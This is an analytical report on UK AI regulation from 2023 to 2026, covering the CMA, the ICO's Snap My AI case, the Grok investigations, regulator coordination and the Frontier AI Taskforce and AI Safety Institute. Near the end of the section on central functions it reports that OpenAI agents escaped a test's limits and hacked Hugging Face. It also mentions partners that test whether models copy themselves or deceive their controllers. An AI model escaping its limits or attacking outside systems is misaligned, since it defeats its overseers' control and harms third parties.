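| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: outside the rules | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it |

These cases concerned the developers of some of the world's most advanced models, which was as far up the supply chain as any UK regulator went in this period. But the CMA was examining who controlled the developers, so it had no reason to test whether their models were safe. It blocked nothing and imposed no conditions. It took 15 months to decide that it could not investigate the Microsoft and OpenAI partnership as a merger, and both companies released many new products in that time.

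The CMA had promised another update on foundation models for autumn 2024. At the end of 2025, the last entry in the review's timetable on the CMA's website was still the technical report of 16 April 2024, and the CMA said it was building its AI work into its other activities. One result was that in October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which covered the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant. The CMA could now set binding rules for a leading developer, but only for its search business.

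### The ICO and Snap's chatbot

The ICO's case against Snap concerned My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat. Snap launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all its UK users on 19 April. Snapchat then had about 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of the early version's average daily users were aged 13 to 17.

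That figure comes from the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which also explains how the chatbot worked. Snap sent each question to OpenAI with some of the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether they were under 18, their city if they had shared their location, and its instructions for how the chatbot should behave. OpenAI's model produced a reply, which Snap checked against a list of terms before showing it to the user. If the question suggested an interest in buying something, Snap also sent it to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement.

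Data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The ICO suspected that Snap had not done this properly. The main events were:

- 20 April 2023: ICO staff meet Snap at the company's request, the day after the full launch, and ask for its answers to Almond's eight questions.
- 17 May: The ICO asks for Snap's risk assessment. Snap does not want to share it yet, describing it as a "live document".
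- 19 May: The ICO issues a formal notice requiring Snap to provide every version.
- 5 June: Snap hands over four complete versions, after first sending some with parts blacked out.
- 23 June: The ICO opens an investigation and demands more documents.
- 6 October: The ICO issues a preliminary enforcement notice.
- 22 November: Snap provides a fifth version of the assessment.
- 14 December: Snap puts its case to the ICO at a hearing.
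- 21 May 2024: The ICO closes the case without an enforcement notice.

In the preliminary notice, the ICO said that Snap appeared to have described its processing inadequately and to have paid too little attention to what generative AI changed. It was concerned about marketing to teenagers and about sensitive information, such as health details, that users might share with a chatbot. If the ICO had made the notice final, Snap would have had to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had completed an acceptable assessment.

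The fifth version of Snap's risk assessment satisfied the ICO. It described the processing in much more detail, covered the specific risks to 13- to 17-year-olds and explained how Snap would reduce them. The ICO dropped a second allegation, that Snap should have consulted it before the launch. The first four versions had recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers, which would have required consultation, but the ICO accepted a signed statement that this was a mistake.

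The ICO obtained a better risk assessment from Snap without needing a final order, and it warned other companies to consider data protection risks before releasing similar products. However, Snap did not produce an acceptable version until almost nine months after My AI's first launch, and the chatbot remained available throughout the investigation. The ICO judged only whether Snap had met its duties to assess risks and consult, not whether the rest of My AI's processing was lawful. The case is good evidence that the ICO could obtain a company's paperwork and find weaknesses in it, but not that it could carry out a technical audit.

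The ICO also took no action against OpenAI, whose model produced the replies. It addressed the decision to two Snap companies and concluded that Snap Inc. alone was responsible for deciding how My AI used personal data. That was reasonable for this product, but data protection law could also be applied to the developer. At the end of March 2023, before the ICO had met Snap about My AI, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the European regulation on which the UK's is closely modelled. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

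### The Grok investigations of 2026

By 2026 the ICO was willing to investigate a developer directly. In early January that year, people were using Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Many of the images spread on the social network X, which belonged to the same group. On 3 February the ICO opened formal investigations into xAI and the company responsible for X in Europe, to examine whether they had used personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok.

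The ICO opened these investigations about a month after the images became a public scandal, but it opened the Snap investigation nearly four months after My AI first launched. This comparison makes the ICO look somewhat better than it should, because Grok had been available long before January 2026 and the harm was obvious by then. With Snap, the ICO was looking for risks the company might have missed, before anyone had shown that My AI had hurt a particular child.

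The ICO could also reach the developer more easily in Grok's case, because xAI offered the chatbot to the public itself and belonged to the same group as the social network. With Snap, the ICO would have had to trace a problem from Snap's product back to a model supplied by OpenAI, a separate company.

Ofcom had moved even faster, opening an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It could examine how X dealt with the illegal images posted there, but said in February that it could not investigate their creation on Grok's separate app and website, because the Act did not cover every chatbot.

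## Coordination between regulators and central government

Under the 2023 plan, regulators would settle shared problems among themselves, and teams in central government would look for risks that no regulator covered. Ofcom later found that the Online Safety Act did not cover Grok's separate app, which only the government and Parliament could change.

### The route for a risk that no regulator owned

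Suppose a new language model makes it much easier to write convincing scam messages. The FCA might see more fraud against bank customers, Ofcom more fraudulent posts on social media, and the ICO more misuse of stolen personal data. Each could act against companies in its own field, but none would be responsible for the model, so they would have to tell DSIT what they were seeing. DSIT's risk team would combine the reports and work out whether anyone had the power to deal with the cause. If nobody did, ministers would have to put a department in charge or ask Parliament to change the law.

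On 21 November 2023, Lord Griffiths of Burry Port asked four regulators which of them would contact the others about a gap that affected them all. Stephen Almond of the ICO gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee two examples of coordination. The ICO knew its guidance on fairness in AI would overlap with equality law, so it contacted the EHRC at the outset. After the CMA published its report on foundation models, people began to debate whether competition law and data protection law conflicted over open and closed models, and the CMA and ICO agreed to publish a joint statement.

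In both examples, two regulators already had powers over the same problem and had good reason to consult each other, because otherwise they might give companies contradictory advice. No regulator has the same incentive to contact others about a risk outside everyone's remit. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom accepted this distinction, saying that regulators dealt with overlaps reasonably well but that gaps were a bigger challenge, especially when they had to be dealt with quickly. Anna Boaden said the EHRC had not identified any gaps so far. This is weak evidence that there were none, since the commission was new to the subject and had no AI governance specialists to look for them.

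### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The CMA, ICO and Ofcom formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum has no legal powers of its own. Its members share research, publish joint papers and try to interpret related rules consistently, but each still decides what to do within its own remit.

The DRCF was working on AI well before the white paper. According to its *Response to the Government's White Paper* (2023), its members had studied the benefits and harms of algorithms, the market for outside auditors, and how buyers of algorithms could get enough information about them. The CMA and ICO had also worked together on Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of proposals for changing how advertisers track people online. The proposals were a good test of cooperation between the two regulators because they raised both competition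 and privacy questions.

For 2023–24, the DRCF planned to:

- work out how the white paper's five principles applied within its members' remits, beginning with a detailed comparison of what each meant by fairness
- build its members' skills and follow developments in AI, including generative AI
- finish researching an advice service for companies whose products fell under several regulators.

Ten regulators from outside the DRCF also attended its quarterly roundtables. The ICO, a DRCF member, had hosted a working group on AI since 2019, with 27 UK regulators and six other bodies as members. The DRCF told the government it was open to discussing how it might help less well-equipped regulators.

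These arrangements let regulators exchange information, and in 2023 they were more developed than any in central government. But fewer than a third of the UK's 90 or so regulators belonged to the ICO's group, and the DRCF planned to examine generative AI only in its own members' areas. The DRCF also could not refer a problem to a regulator that lacked the power to deal with it.

The EHRC was not a member of the DRCF, although discrimination is one of the most likely harms from AI. Boaden did not see this as a particular difficulty, telling the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the commission had a good relationship with the DRCF and worked with it effectively, though as a smaller player. The ICO's early call about its fairness guidance supports her account. Still, this arrangement relied on members choosing to consult the EHRC, which took no part when the four members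 agreed their priorities. With so few staff to spare, the EHRC might also have struggled to participate as a member.

### The AI and Digital Hub

The advice service that the DRCF had been researching became the AI and Digital Hub, for which the government had promised £2 million. A company could send the hub a question that involved more than one of the four regulators and receive a single answer. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended a sandbox shared by several regulators, but the hub did not let companies test products.

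Teh said he was not worried about large companies, which could afford to work out the rules, but that start-ups might struggle. The hub therefore made sense for a small company building a financial chatbot, for example, which might otherwise have to ask the FCA and ICO separately and reconcile their answers. It was much less useful for overseeing frontier AI, because the leading developers had their own lawyers and the hub would learn about a risky product only if its developer chose to ask.

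The DRCF opened the hub in April 2024 as a 12-month pilot. The government hoped to use companies' questions to find out where the rules confused them. SCL reported that the government still named the hub as one of its advice services in January 2025. The £800,000 that the DRCF received later that year was for the digital library of rules, not the hub. A library is cheaper to run and can serve more companies, but companies cannot use it to find out how two regulators would treat a product that neither has seen before.

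### The central functions, as promised and as found

DSIT's central functions were to assess risks, support regulators, monitor how well the framework worked, look ahead for new risks, support innovators, educate businesses and the public, and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. DSIT said many of the people it had consulted preferred this arrangement to a new AI regulator.

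The central functions had to do much of what a new regulator might have done, but without its powers. DSIT did not propose to let them direct independent regulators, so they would have to rely on good information, persuasion and access to ministers. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the coordination teams were particularly important for keeping difficult issues from falling between regulators' remits.

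Almost eight months after the white paper, Baroness Harding asked the regulators whether the central risk function existed yet. Teh said he understood that people in DSIT were working on it, but that he did not yet know what form it would take. Almond said the ICO was "keen to see progress in this area", which Harding called a very diplomatic answer.

Almond wanted the function to sit inside government or close to it, because ministers could easily ignore recommendations from a distant body. None of the other three witnesses disagreed. Baroness Stowell was surprised to hear this from regulators, who usually guard their independence, and especially from the ICO, which regulates the government's own use of personal data. She also asked what would happen if the function depended on technology companies for its information and the regulators then depended on the function. Almond replied that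 he would be extremely worried if it heard only from those companies, and that regulators and civil society should also be able to report risks to it.

DSIT told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the central functions had 23 staff. Ten evaluated risk, and 13 covered AI analysis, regulatory coordination and delivery. If all 13 had worked only on coordination, each would have dealt with about seven regulators. The minister added that other bodies supported the work, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that promotes responsible uses of data and AI.

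The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology could have assigned more staff to the central functions, which were meant to coordinate the regulators. It had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, in its AI policy directorate and the new AI Safety Institute. If those 160 included the central functions' staff, only about one in seven worked on coordination.

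The committee concluded in February 2024 that the pace was "inadequate" and that this reflected the government's priorities. It asked DSIT to put resources into the coordination teams first, and to publish an update on their staffing and progress. It also wanted the teams to work with regulators on guidance for problems that no single regulator's remit covers, such as the inaccurate answers that language models give in every sector.

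The committee slightly overstated one part of this criticism. It wrote that regulators were unaware of the central function's status, but Teh had said that Ofcom was talking to the officials involved and was not struggling to engage with them. The regulators knew that something was under way but lacked a working team that they could send problems to and expect decisions from. The staffing figures support the committee's more important point about priorities.

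### The government's reply

DSIT published its response to the white paper consultation four days after the committee's report. The response described a risk team with experts in data science, engineering, economics and law, which would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and look for risks that no regulator covered. DSIT also promised a steering committee of government and regulator representatives.

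Donelan replied to the committee in April. She wrote that the government had set up risk assessment first and that formal structures for coordinating regulators were the next step. The risk team now had a name, the Central AI Risk Function. These were the main commitments at each date:

| Commitment | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk team | Recruited | Running the AI Risk Register |
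| Consultation on the risk work | Planned for 2024 | Planned for the spring |
| Steering committee | Due by spring | Not yet established |
| Guidance on applying the principles | First version published | Update planned by the summer |
| Review of gaps in regulators' powers | Promised without a date | Promised again without a date |

Donelan's decision to start with the risk register was defensible, because a coordination team needs to know which risks to coordinate. The register was also meant to cover both catastrophic risks and everyday ones such as bias, so it could have included frontier AI dangers that no sector regulator would record. Even so, more than a year after the white paper, the government had set up a way to identify risks but not yet a way to agree with regulators on who should deal with them. Donelan pointed out that regulators were already coordinating through the DRCF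 and the ICO's working group, but they had been doing so before the white paper, and the government had still thought central coordination necessary.

She did not give the committee the update it had requested on staffing for the central functions, but she reported that the AI Safety Institute had taken on 30 technical experts.

Donelan explained that many different departments were responsible for AI risks, and that the Central AI Risk Function coordinated their work. The Home Office, for instance, was responsible for fraud. In the scam example, it could work with the police and ask the model's developer for better safeguards, but responsibility for a risk does not give a department the power to make a developer change its model.

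Outside commentators were divided on the February response. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with building its own expertise through the risk function and the AI Safety Institute. Sanchez-Graells, in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation* (2024), thought the government was congratulating itself on a system still "under construction". Both descriptions fit the evidence, because DSIT had hired people who could study AI risks but had not yet formally linked them to the regulators.

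### The request for strategic updates

In February 2024 ministers also asked regulators to explain themselves in public. They wrote to 13 regulators, and to the Office for Product Safety and Standards inside the business department, requesting an update on each one's strategic approach to AI by 30 April. The 13 were:

- the four DRCF members
- the EHRC, MHRA and HSE
- the Bank of England, the Legal Services Board and the Office for Nuclear Regulation
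- Ofgem, Ofqual and Ofsted, which inspects schools and children's services.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology encouraged regulators to report what they were doing to follow the white paper, the AI risks in their sectors, and their plans for the next 12 months. It also wanted each regulator to compare its current capability with what it thought it needed, and to say how it would get the right skills and structures.

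In June 2023, ministers denied that Ofgem and the Office for Product Safety and Standards were directly responsible for regulating AI. The government later asked both for an AI strategy, which made it harder for either to keep treating AI as someone else's responsibility.

Publication put the most pressure on regulators. A regulator that had done little would have to admit it or publish an update with little detail, and MPs, companies and campaigners could compare that update with those of other regulators. DSIT also said it would use the updates to help decide whether regulators needed a legal duty to consider the principles. Thirteen regulators published updates.

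However, the request had several weaknesses as a check on capacity. Regulators judged themselves, chose their own format and faced no penalty for leaving something out. A regulator that wanted more money had reason to stress its shortages, while one that wanted to avoid a new legal duty had reason to sound well prepared. Without a common measure of skills or staffing, officials could not easily tell whether regulators differed in readiness or only in how they presented themselves.

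The updates were even less suited to finding gaps. DSIT asked each regulator about risks in the sectors and activities it regulated, so all 14 could answer fully and honestly without mentioning a risk that fell outside every regulator's remit. To find such a risk, a central team would have to read the answers together and notice what was missing. DSIT would also receive no answer for sectors without a regulator.

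### What happened to the gap analysis

In an interim report on AI governance in August 2023, the Commons committee called for a regulatory gap analysis, a systematic review of where regulators' powers and remits fell short. DSIT accepted the idea six months later, promising to work with departments and regulators to "analyse and review potential gaps".

Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed the decision in the committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step* (2024). He said he looked forward to the regulators' April updates and thought the central function should give them direction in the meantime. He told PoliticsHome that a gap in regulators' powers would be a reason to speed up regulation, but that the central function seemed designed to keep on top of this. The central function's team had not yet formalised its work with regulators.

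The six-month delay to the analysis held up most of the possible remedies, because ministers could not sensibly choose between extending a regulator's remit, creating a shared power and leaving the law alone until they knew where the gaps were. Donelan's early findings on developers, in April 2024, dealt with responsibility along the supply chain, only part of what a full comparison of regulators' powers would cover.

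It is unclear whether officials completed the analysis. A published version and a record of the steering committee's meetings are both hard to find, and the general election in July 2024 brought in new ministers with their own plans. Parliament was also slow to return to the subject. During the November 2023 hearing, Lord Griffiths had complained that committee findings could take months to reach the floor of the House. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that peers debated his committee's report on 21 November 2024, exactly a year after that hearing and more than nine months after publication.

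### The central functions by 2026

The Central AI Risk Function continued after the change of government. According to SCL, ministers said in January 2025 that it worked with the AI Safety Institute and helped departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks. This was close to Donelan's account but emphasised departments more than regulators. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI, a narrower question than ministers had asked in 2024.

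In July 2026, on his first day as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished DSIT, the department that housed the function. The Institute for Government reports that responsibility for AI passed to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan remained AI minister and now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. It is not clear where the risk and coordination teams went.

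Computer Weekly reported that the government told peers it wanted AI to be central to its policy, with the Prime Minister's Office directly involved. A team at the centre of government would have the influence over other departments that Almond had asked for in 2023. But the reorganisation also moved digital policy to the culture department, so officials who had handled AI and digital regulation within one department now had to coordinate across several.

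In July 2026, several OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. A UK parliamentary committee asked Narayan what the incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework in a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (UK Parliament, 2026). The committee put the question to a minister because the risk did not fall within any one sector and no UK regulator was responsible for how a developer tests its agents.

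## The Frontier AI Taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

In 2023 the government set up a team, separate from the regulators, to study the risks of frontier AI. Ministers first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The team hired specialists quickly and persuaded leading developers to let it test their models, but it had no legal power over the developers.

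### Money, recruitment and computing

Ministers announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the money covered the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, an average of about £50 million a year. He said the government would keep funding at that level until the end of the decade. A researcher considering leaving a technology company could therefore expect a Taskforce job to last. The £10 million offered to regulators in February 2024 came with no promise of renewal.

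Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the Taskforce's unpaid chair in June. In the Taskforce's first progress report, published on 7 September, he wrote that DSIT had employed only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived, who had three years' experience in the field (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). After 11 weeks, the research team had more than 50 years of combined experience. By the second report, on 30 October, it had 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), which Hogarth (2023) described as a tripling of the team's capacity.

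Total experience is an odd way to measure a team, because ten people with 15 years each and 50 people with three years each would both produce Hogarth's figure of 150. It also does not show how much time each person gave to the Taskforce. Yarin Gal, its research director, for example, kept his post at the University of Oxford. The AI Safety Institute (2024) gave a more useful number in May 2024, when it reported that it had over 30 technical researchers.

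Hogarth said the Taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Companies offered much higher pay, more prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. He wrote that the Taskforce could not compete on pay but could compete "on mission". The ICO said the same of its own recruitment, but the Taskforce could also offer researchers work close to what they would do at a leading developer. Its chair also reported directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary.

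Retaining staff was difficult even with these advantages. In October 2023 Hogarth announced that Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, was joining the work. She had left by February 2024, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), although the Institute had by then hired other well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield.

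Many of the people the Taskforce wanted also had financial or professional ties to AI companies. Michelle Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December that, by some accounts, everyone who truly understood frontier AI could fit into one train carriage. Hogarth had agreed to sell all his holdings related to the Taskforce's work, at their value when he was appointed, so he could not profit from the role. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, said she had gone through his investments line by line. DSIT did not normally publish such details, so MPs had to rely on her account.

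The Taskforce brought in outside organisations for skills it lacked. By the end of October it had 11 partners, including:

- ARC Evals, which tests whether a model could copy itself and operate without human help
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company
- the Collective Intelligence Project, which helped design tests for social harms
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models might deceive the people who control them.

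None of the 11 was a regulator. None of the first seven members of the Taskforce's advisory board came from a regulator either, though they included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and a leading family doctor. This membership suited a team that expected to test whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it left nobody on the original board with the job of saying what a regulator would need to know.

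The Taskforce initially worked with the prime minister's data science team on computing power. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips, which Donelan expected to come into use in summer 2024. She told MPs that the public computing resource was for researchers and that DSIT was still deciding how smaller businesses might use it. She did not mention regulators, who would need similar computing power to test large models themselves.

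### A comparison with the regulators

The table sets the new team's resources beside some of the regulators' figures from about the same time.

| Body | Date | Resources | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce and Institute | 2023–24 and 2024–25 | £100 million | Two years of work |
| EHRC | 2022–23 | About £160,000 | AI work, besides staff costs |
| DSIT | December 2023 | About 120 people | Teams working only on AI |
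| AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Over 30 people | Technical researchers |
| ICO | October 2023 | 9 FTE | AI governance staff |
| MHRA | October 2023 | 1.5 FTE | AI governance staff |
| Ofcom | October 2023 | About 50 people | Data science and machine-learning staff |
| FCA | October 2023 | More than 75 people | Data scientists |

The Taskforce's average of £50 million a year was about 300 times what the EHRC spent on AI in 2022–23. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the EHRC's figure excludes the staff who did most of its AI work, while the Taskforce had to pay its researchers from its £100 million. The ratio also compares an allocation announced in advance with money already spent.

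Comparing whole organisations produces the opposite result. The FCA spent £585 million in 2020–21, more than ten times the Taskforce's annual average, but it used the money to supervise thousands of financial firms. Ofcom and the FCA also each had more data scientists in October 2023 than the Institute had technical researchers the following May, although most of those data scientists had other work to do.

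The figure of 120 people at DSIT, which Munby gave in mid-December 2023, is also a poor guide to technical strength, since many of them wrote policy. DSIT's other count, of more than 160 by the end of the year, was probably based on a different definition of its AI teams.

The figures support the narrower conclusion that, within about a year, the government had created a sizeable team whose main job was to test frontier models. None of the regulators' published figures identifies a comparable team.

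### The Bletchley summit

The government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Six days later, Matt Clifford, who had represented the prime minister in preparing for the summit, explained its purpose to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4. Clifford expected developers to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they would release in 2024, and said nobody could predict what those models would be able to do.

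Clifford gave two reasons for involving governments in testing AI models. Companies lacked the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help with the most serious biological or cyber attacks. They also had a growing incentive to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but it had no significant competitor at the time, and Clifford thought it would face much more commercial pressure with its next model.

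On the first day, Taskforce researchers opened the discussions with ten-minute demonstrations of risks. One showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Mian acknowledged that much of the research behind the demonstrations had not yet gone through peer review.

All 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to produce a scientific report on those risks, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and member of the Taskforce's advisory board. Clifford confirmed that the declaration was not a treaty and created no formal obligations.

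At a smaller meeting on the second day, nine AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments were those of the G7 countries and a few partners, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia. China did not attend this meeting, though it attended a separate one for ministers that day. Clifford said this was because Chinese developers did not serve Western customers and the UK did not cooperate with China on security, not because of a disagreement at the summit.

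### What the Institute could and could not do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the new body's role. The Institute would test advanced models, research safety and help others share information. DSIT wrote that the Institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It also would not declare any model safe, because tests might miss some of a model's capabilities.

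As part of DSIT, the Institute had no legal powers of its own over developers. If its researchers had found in 2023 that an unreleased model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon, they could have told the developer and warned ministers, but they could not have ordered the developer to fix the model or delay its release. They also could not have forced the developer to give them access to the model.

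The Institute therefore depended on agreements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised the Taskforce access in June 2023, and officials were still negotiating the details in November. Clifford told MPs that the agreements were very complex because of concerns about security, trade secrets and intellectual property. He said the wider summit agreement was non-binding and that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

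Part of the negotiation was about keeping the government's information confidential, because testers may have to enter sensitive questions to find out whether a model can help with an attack. Clifford said the agreements prevented developers from using those questions to train later models.

The Institute did not ask for the models' weights at that stage. Clifford argued that testers needed only the access the public would have. If a model was offered only as a chatbot, the government could test the chatbot. It should also test fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune the model, and examine the full model if the developer planned to publish the weights.

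This is a sensible rule for finding out what ordinary customers could do with a model. It works less well if someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove filters that a customer cannot. Researchers also need the weights to study how a model works internally, which the Taskforce had said it wanted to do. They could practise on models with published weights, but the results might not apply to the most advanced models.

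The AI Safety Institute said that once it had access to a model, it sent hundreds of automated questions to get a quick measure of the model's abilities, then had specialists probe it for particular threats. It also ran studies, similar to medical trials, in which beginners or students attempted a potentially harmful task with a model's help. If people with the model do much better than similar people without it, the model may be adding to the risk. The Institute stressed that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

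### The dispute over access in 2024

By spring 2024 there were doubts about whether companies were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. In its May report, the Commons committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. It asked the next government to say which models the Institute had tested and what it had found, and to name any developer that had refused access and give that developer's reasons.

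Two companies had already explained their difficulties in interviews with Politico that April. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of testing before release but said it was very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different body in every country, and said Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Repeating the same tests in ten countries would waste the time of scarce experts, so Clegg's objection is a good reason for countries to share results, but it does not justify a company missing a test it had agreed to.

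The government said that testing was under way. As techUK reported in February 2024, the Institute said in its third progress report that it was testing advanced models before their release. The Institute later said it had evaluated 16 models in its first year. The committee's question can't be answered from that total, which combines models tested before and after release and does not show who refused. A public list of refusals is hard to find.

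Better evidence of access came in late 2024, when the UK and US institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic in November and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Voluntary access could therefore work with leading developers. It was least dependable when a developer was in a hurry or expected a bad result, which is when outside testing matters most.

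### What part the regulators played

A week before the summit, on 25 October 2023, MPs asked representatives of the four DRCF members and the forum's chief executive about their involvement. They told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the following:

| Organisation | Attendance at the main summit | Other involvement | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Chief executive invited but unable to go | Seconded one person to the government's team | None for her absence |
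| CMA | Not part of it | Events around the summit | The summit was about frontier safety, and the CMA's work was competition and consumer protection |
| ICO | Not represented | Joint DRCF event | None |
| FCA | Witness had no invitation | Events around the summit | None |
| DRCF | Chief executive not attending | Events around the summit and talks with DSIT | Frontier risks fell mostly outside its work |

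Ofcom made the clearest contribution. Dame Melanie Dawes said its secondee was helping the government's team understand technology and industry issues in detail, but she did not say whether the secondee worked on any tests. She herself was invited to the day that DSIT was organising, and she described missing it as "extremely disappointing".

Jessica Rusu's answer for the FCA was less complete. An MP asked her whether the FCA had helped prepare for the summit and whether she had been invited. She answered only the second question, which does not rule out some involvement by her colleagues.

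The regulators took part in the "AI Fringe", a series of public events around the summit. Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, said all four members would be represented at an event about their work during the summit week. This let them explain their approach to a wider audience, but the negotiations between governments and developers about testing took place elsewhere.

The evidence is less clear on whether regulators helped to design the Taskforce's tests. No witness at the hearings of 25 October, 8 November and 13 December described a regulator doing so. But MPs did not ask the regulators about it directly, and the EHRC, MHRA and HSE did not give evidence at any of the hearings, so a small contribution could easily have gone unmentioned.

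The hearings also contain no account of a regulator receiving test results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised in its founding paper for the Institute to share findings with regulators where appropriate. It said the Institute might develop tools to check whether AI systems complied with UK rules, and planned for the Institute to pass information to the Central AI Risk Function. DSIT did not say which results regulators would receive or how soon.

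On 8 November, Greg Clark pressed Mian on this. The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, had said that America's new institute would give US regulators technical guidance, and Clark asked whether the UK's would do the same. Mian thought it was too early to say. He gave the example of AI adding to risks across the financial system, which the Institute might one day measure and report to the financial regulators, though nobody had yet worked out how to run such a test.

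When Donelan listed the Institute's functions in December, she described information exchange as a way to support other countries and did not mention UK regulators. She may have been summarising, since the founding paper included regulators. But she offered to show MPs the summit demonstrations in private in the new year, and the record of the hearing contains no similar offer to regulators.

The demonstration about social class shows why regulators might have wanted to see the results. Class is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act 2010, so the EHRC could not have treated the result as evidence of unlawful discrimination. But the commission, which had no data scientists of its own that autumn, could have asked the Taskforce to repeat the test using cues about a user's race or sex.

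### Whether limited resources explain it

Ofcom said it would need new resources to do more on AI, and the EHRC said it could not afford data scientists or AI court cases. These statements are good evidence that money limited some regulators' work on AI generally, but neither concerned the summit or the testing of frontier models. No regulator at the three hearings said that a lack of money or staff had kept it out of the summit or the Taskforce's work.

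John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, came somewhat closer to explaining how a shortage might affect engagement. He told MPs that whatever the ICO spent on one area was unavailable for another, and that it had to keep some capacity free for new technologies. But he was answering a question about facial recognition and did not connect these constraints to the ICO's absence from Bletchley.

Some absences had no stated cause. Edwards answered "No" when an MP asked whether the ICO was represented, and nobody asked him why. Rusu gave no reason for not being invited, and may not have known one. The regulators also had limited resources, but that alone does not show that underfunding caused these absences.

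Witnesses who gave a reason for their regulators' limited involvement in the summit cited their remit. Will Hayter said the CMA was outside the main summit because the discussion concerned frontier safety. Jones gave much the same reason for the DRCF's limited role in organising it. The government also controlled the guest list, so even a well-funded regulator could not have attended without an invitation.

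Resources probably had some effect. The MHRA had the equivalent of 1.5 people on AI governance, so lending one to the Taskforce for three months would have removed most of its specialist capacity. Ofcom could spare someone more easily because it had about 50 people working on data science and machine learning. Small regulators may also have been less likely to ask for test results if they had nobody who could interpret them.

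But money alone does not explain which regulators were involved. The FCA had more data scientists than Ofcom and could raise its income from fees, yet its witness had not been invited. The CMA had enough staff to complete a large review of foundation models that September, but it still regarded frontier safety as a subject for others. If resources had been the main obstacle, these two regulators should have been among the most involved.

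The regulators' legal remits and the government's decision to build a separate team explain more of the regulators' low engagement with the government's frontier AI work than limited resources do. The evidence from the hearings therefore does not show that limited resources caused it. Resources may have had more effect on how regulators could have used the results of that work, but there is too little evidence of results reaching them in 2023 to test this.

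### Pooled expertise or "all eyes, no hands"

The government had a good case for putting its experts in a single team. Few suitable people were available, so pooling them made sense for the same reasons as the shared hub that the Alan Turing Institute had proposed in 2022. Assessing several of the risks also required secret information that sector regulators did not have.

Katherine Fletcher, an MP on the committee, worried about how a small business could check a model bought from a much larger company. Mian replied that testing the underlying model would give such businesses confidence without each having to repeat the tests. This is one of the strongest arguments for the Institute, but it depends on small businesses learning enough from the Institute's tests. A company choosing a model for a recruitment tool needs to know whether the model is biased when it ranks applicants, and a test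 of whether it can help with cyberattacks would not show that.

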